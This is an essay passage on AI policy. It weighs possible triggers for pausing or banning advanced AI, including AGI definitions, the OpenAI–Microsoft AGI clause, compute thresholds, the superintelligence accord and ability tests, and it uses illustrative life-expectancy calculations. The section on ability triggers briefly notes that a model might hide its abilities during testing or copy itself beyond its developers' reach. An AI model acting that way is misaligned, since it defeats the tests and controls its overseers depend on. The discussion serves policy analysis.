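"Turn on your headlights when it gets dark" is sound advice, although nobody can say exactly when dusk ends, because a driver who is ten minutes late usually comes to no harm. But a police officer who wants to fine her needs a standard they can both check, so many traffic laws set a time, such as half an hour after sunset. That time doesn't define darkness, and it is wrong on a foggy afternoon, but anyone with a watch can apply it. A rule about AGI needs a similar trigger, one that people can observe before the danger begins and that is a reasonably good sign of danger.

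Bostrom thinks a law allowing AGI only once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that it could be hard to specify the criteria precisely enough. A government or treaty organisation has to write those criteria down, whereas a leading developer that pauses by choice can examine its own system and decide without them.

### The cost of a misplaced trigger

A badly placed trigger can stop a safe system or let a dangerous one through. Bostrom doesn't compare these two mistakes, but his undiscounted formula can measure the loss from each. If a launch is sure to succeed and gives people 1,400 years of life, a year's delay reduces that by 34 years, or 2.4%. If it gives them 60 years, the delay reduces that by half a year, or 0.8%.

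Now suppose that a dangerous system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that a year's pause would remove this risk completely, and that a safe system has no risk to remove. (These figures are invented.)

| Life expectancy after launch | Loss from pausing a safe system | Loss from not pausing a dangerous one | Chance of danger above which a pause pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 34 years | 106 years | 24% |
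| 60 years | 6 months | 5.5 years | 8% |

In the top row, pausing a dangerous system saves 10% of 1,400 years, or 140 years, but the delay takes away 34 of them. Pausing is worthwhile on average if at least about one in four systems is dangerous. With 60 years at stake, one in twelve is enough.

Suppose one in ten of the systems a rule covers is dangerous. Pausing them all for a year shortens people's lives by an average of 20 years if the systems offer 1,400 years of life, but lengthens people's lives by more than a month if the systems offer 60. Whether "Pause every AGI for a year" is a good rule therefore depends on what AGI means, even when the danger is the same.

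A trigger that separates safe systems from dangerous ones can solve this problem without a definition of AGI. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones. A third of the flagged systems are then dangerous, which is above both cut-offs in the table. Only about one in 70 of the unflagged systems is dangerous, which is below both. Pausing only the flagged systems is therefore the right rule for either machine.

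The cut-offs are for a pause that removes nearly all the risk. If every system also had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and no pause could reduce that chance, people would have less to lose by waiting, and the 24% cut-off would fall to about 12%. The cut-offs also leave out discounting. A 3% discount rate makes almost no difference by itself, but if life is also twice as good after the launch, the 24% rises to 39%. Counting future generations changes the answer far more. If the aim is humanity's survival, and other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the pause is worthwhile once the chance of danger is above about 1%.

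The first item on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire is that it comes too early, so people decide it was pointless and are less willing to pause later, when it would have helped. We can estimate the harm from his assumptions about how safety work speeds up once AGI exists. Suppose AGI would arrive with a 20% chance of killing everyone. With no pause, life expectancy is 1,120 years. A pause of 1.3 years once AGI arrives cuts the risk to about 10% and raises life expectancy to 1,215 years. But if the public will tolerate only one pause and developers use it before AGI arrives, while safety work is still reducing the risk by only 5% a year, the risk at launch is about 19% and life expectancy is 1,103 years. In this example, pausing too early is worse than not pausing at all.

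### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with a vague threshold for almost seven years. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 on. OpenAI's public definition of AGI, in its charter, doesn't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work". OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, at Microsoft's expense.

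The parties first defined the threshold in terms of profit. According to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes, an agreement from the previous year put AGI at the point where OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is far easier to measure than intelligence, though "able to generate" still required a forecast. A financial test made some sense because the clause existed to divide money, but profit would be a poor sign of danger or medical usefulness. A company might earn $100 billion from office software, while a system that could design a new virus might earn nothing.

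In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone (Microsoft, 2025). The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but that access was due to expire by 2030 anyway. The panel couldn't make the definition of AGI any clearer, and the companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

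In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped using AGI as a threshold in their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and didn't mention AGI. Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. Less than five months later, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's share of the revenue would have depended on the panel's decision.

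The companies replaced the threshold with dates, which suits a contract because both sides can agree to end payments in 2030 whatever the machines can do by then. A safety rule can't do the same because forecasts of AGI differ by decades. A pause fixed for 2030 might come long before there was anything dangerous to study, or after a launch.

### "Superintelligence" in a petition and an accord

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

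Vagueness is useful in a petition because people who would draw the line in different places can all sign, and tens of thousands have. Turning the text into a law would be harder. Developers train a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and a ban on "development" has to identify which of these training runs are illegal. If it covers only the run that produces a superintelligence, nobody can be sure that the run was illegal until the superintelligence exists.

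The Statement also doesn't specify which scientists have to agree before the ban is lifted, or how many. Those scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone has one to examine. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system, a ban that covered confined systems would prevent the work most likely to produce the consensus.

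A supporter could reply that the Statement sets a direction and leaves the drafting to legislators, and that people who want to build something so dangerous should have to prove it safe first. That is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators would still have to choose a line, and some signatories would probably disagree with where they drew it.

The term became even looser in September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. These commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models",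 whether or not the models are superintelligent.

An executive order issued the same day does define the term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so it could include a spam filter. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term for something else.

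The order applies only to the executive branch and changes no statute, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could enact. In the meantime, a law that banned "superintelligence" would need to define the term itself, and if it used the order's meaning, it would ban spam filters.

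The accord has no threshold, so companies can start applying it without arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But it is little help in deciding when to pause, because the four layers don't include a test result that would stop a launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could test for the same danger and reach different answers. The accord is also voluntary. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually specify test results that would stop a launch.

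### Limits on computing power

Two companion bills in Congress combine a ban on superintelligence with a measurable trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) until a federal review process was running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee.

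With a penalty like that, developers need to know in advance what is illegal. Before training begins, they can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Inspectors can check the estimate by tracking the chips, and nobody has to decide whether the resulting model is AGI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, applies the same idea to a treaty. Its November 2025 draft would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. The draft forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². MIRI accepts that such a treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

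Both limits are low compared with current practice. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and, by outside estimates, trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most systems just above either limit are therefore probably no more dangerous than chatbots that people have used for years. If fewer than 8% of them were dangerous in the sense of the earlier example, pausing each one for a year would be a mistake for either lifespan in the table. MIRI would reject that calculation because it thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It also wants a margin of safety, since nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Its view looks stronger if future generations count, because the cut-off is then about 1%.

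A fixed limit also goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms let developers do about three times as much each year with the same hardware. After just over two years at that rate, developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that performs as well as one trained today with 10²⁵. After four years, a model trained just below the limit would match one trained today with about 80 times as much computing. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but then more and more ordinary computers could exceed it.

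MIRI's draft addresses this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. That ban brings back some of the vagueness the computing limit was supposed to avoid. Inspectors can count chips, but they need judgement to decide whether a paper on more efficient training is a step towards superintelligence.

Computing limits also apply regardless of what a model is for. A large model that only predicts protein shapes might exceed the limit while offering medical benefits and posing little danger of taking over the world. Lawmakers could exempt narrow models, but they would then have to define "general". And people can make a model more capable without training it further, as when Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with different software.

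One way to handle these errors is to treat the threshold as a presumption that can be challenged. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise and lets the European Commission change the number. This works when the consequence is extra paperwork and safety tests. It would be less suitable for a ban, because developers would have a strong reason to contest every case.

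OpenAI and Microsoft used computing power as a stand-in for AGI. Their 2025 terms set computing thresholds for Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. The thresholds were well above the scale of the leading models of the time.

### Triggers for particular abilities

A rule can instead name the ability that makes AI dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* does this with its three abilities, and OpenAI does it when it assigns its own models a level of cyber risk. Congress may do something similar. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would require disclosures and audits when developers pursue recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to help create its own successors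 with "little human involvement".

A rule triggered by a system's ability to design its own successor tracks the danger more closely than a general definition of AGI does. A system with that ability might not count as AGI if it couldn't write a decent novel, but it would still trigger the rule. The ability is also a leading candidate for causing a sudden jump in risk, and a misplaced threshold does the most harm where risk jumps suddenly.

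"Little human involvement" is also vague, because engineers might approve every change an AI makes to its successor without reading any of them. But people can argue about how involved the engineers were using evidence such as how many changes they rejected and how long they spent on each. People might disagree about whether the same system is AGI because they give different weight to its social skills, and the company's records wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

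Testing for abilities has its own weaknesses. A list of dangerous abilities includes only those that somebody has thought of. A model may do badly on a test because the testers didn't give it the right tools, or because it concealed what it could do. Testing also requires a model, whereas a computing limit can stop a training run before it starts. A test after training may come too late if the system can copy itself out of its developers' reach.

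Lawmakers could use both a computing limit and test results. The limit would determine which systems developers must test, ideally at several points during training, and the results would determine which systems to pause. Because exceeding the limit would lead only to a test, a limit that covered many harmless systems would do much less damage than one that paused them all.

The tests would still have to be quick. The test described earlier detects nine dangerous systems in ten and gives a false alarm for two safe ones in ten. If one system in ten is dangerous and the systems offer people 1,400 years of life, using the test gains them an average of 3.5 years compared with launching every system immediately. But people die while the systems wait for their results, and if the wait is longer than about five weeks, those deaths cancel the gain. If the systems offer only 60 years, the test could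 take almost ten months. Even after regulators had agreed on a trigger and on which systems to test, they would need to know how many years of life a successful launch would offer people before they could decide how long the test should last.
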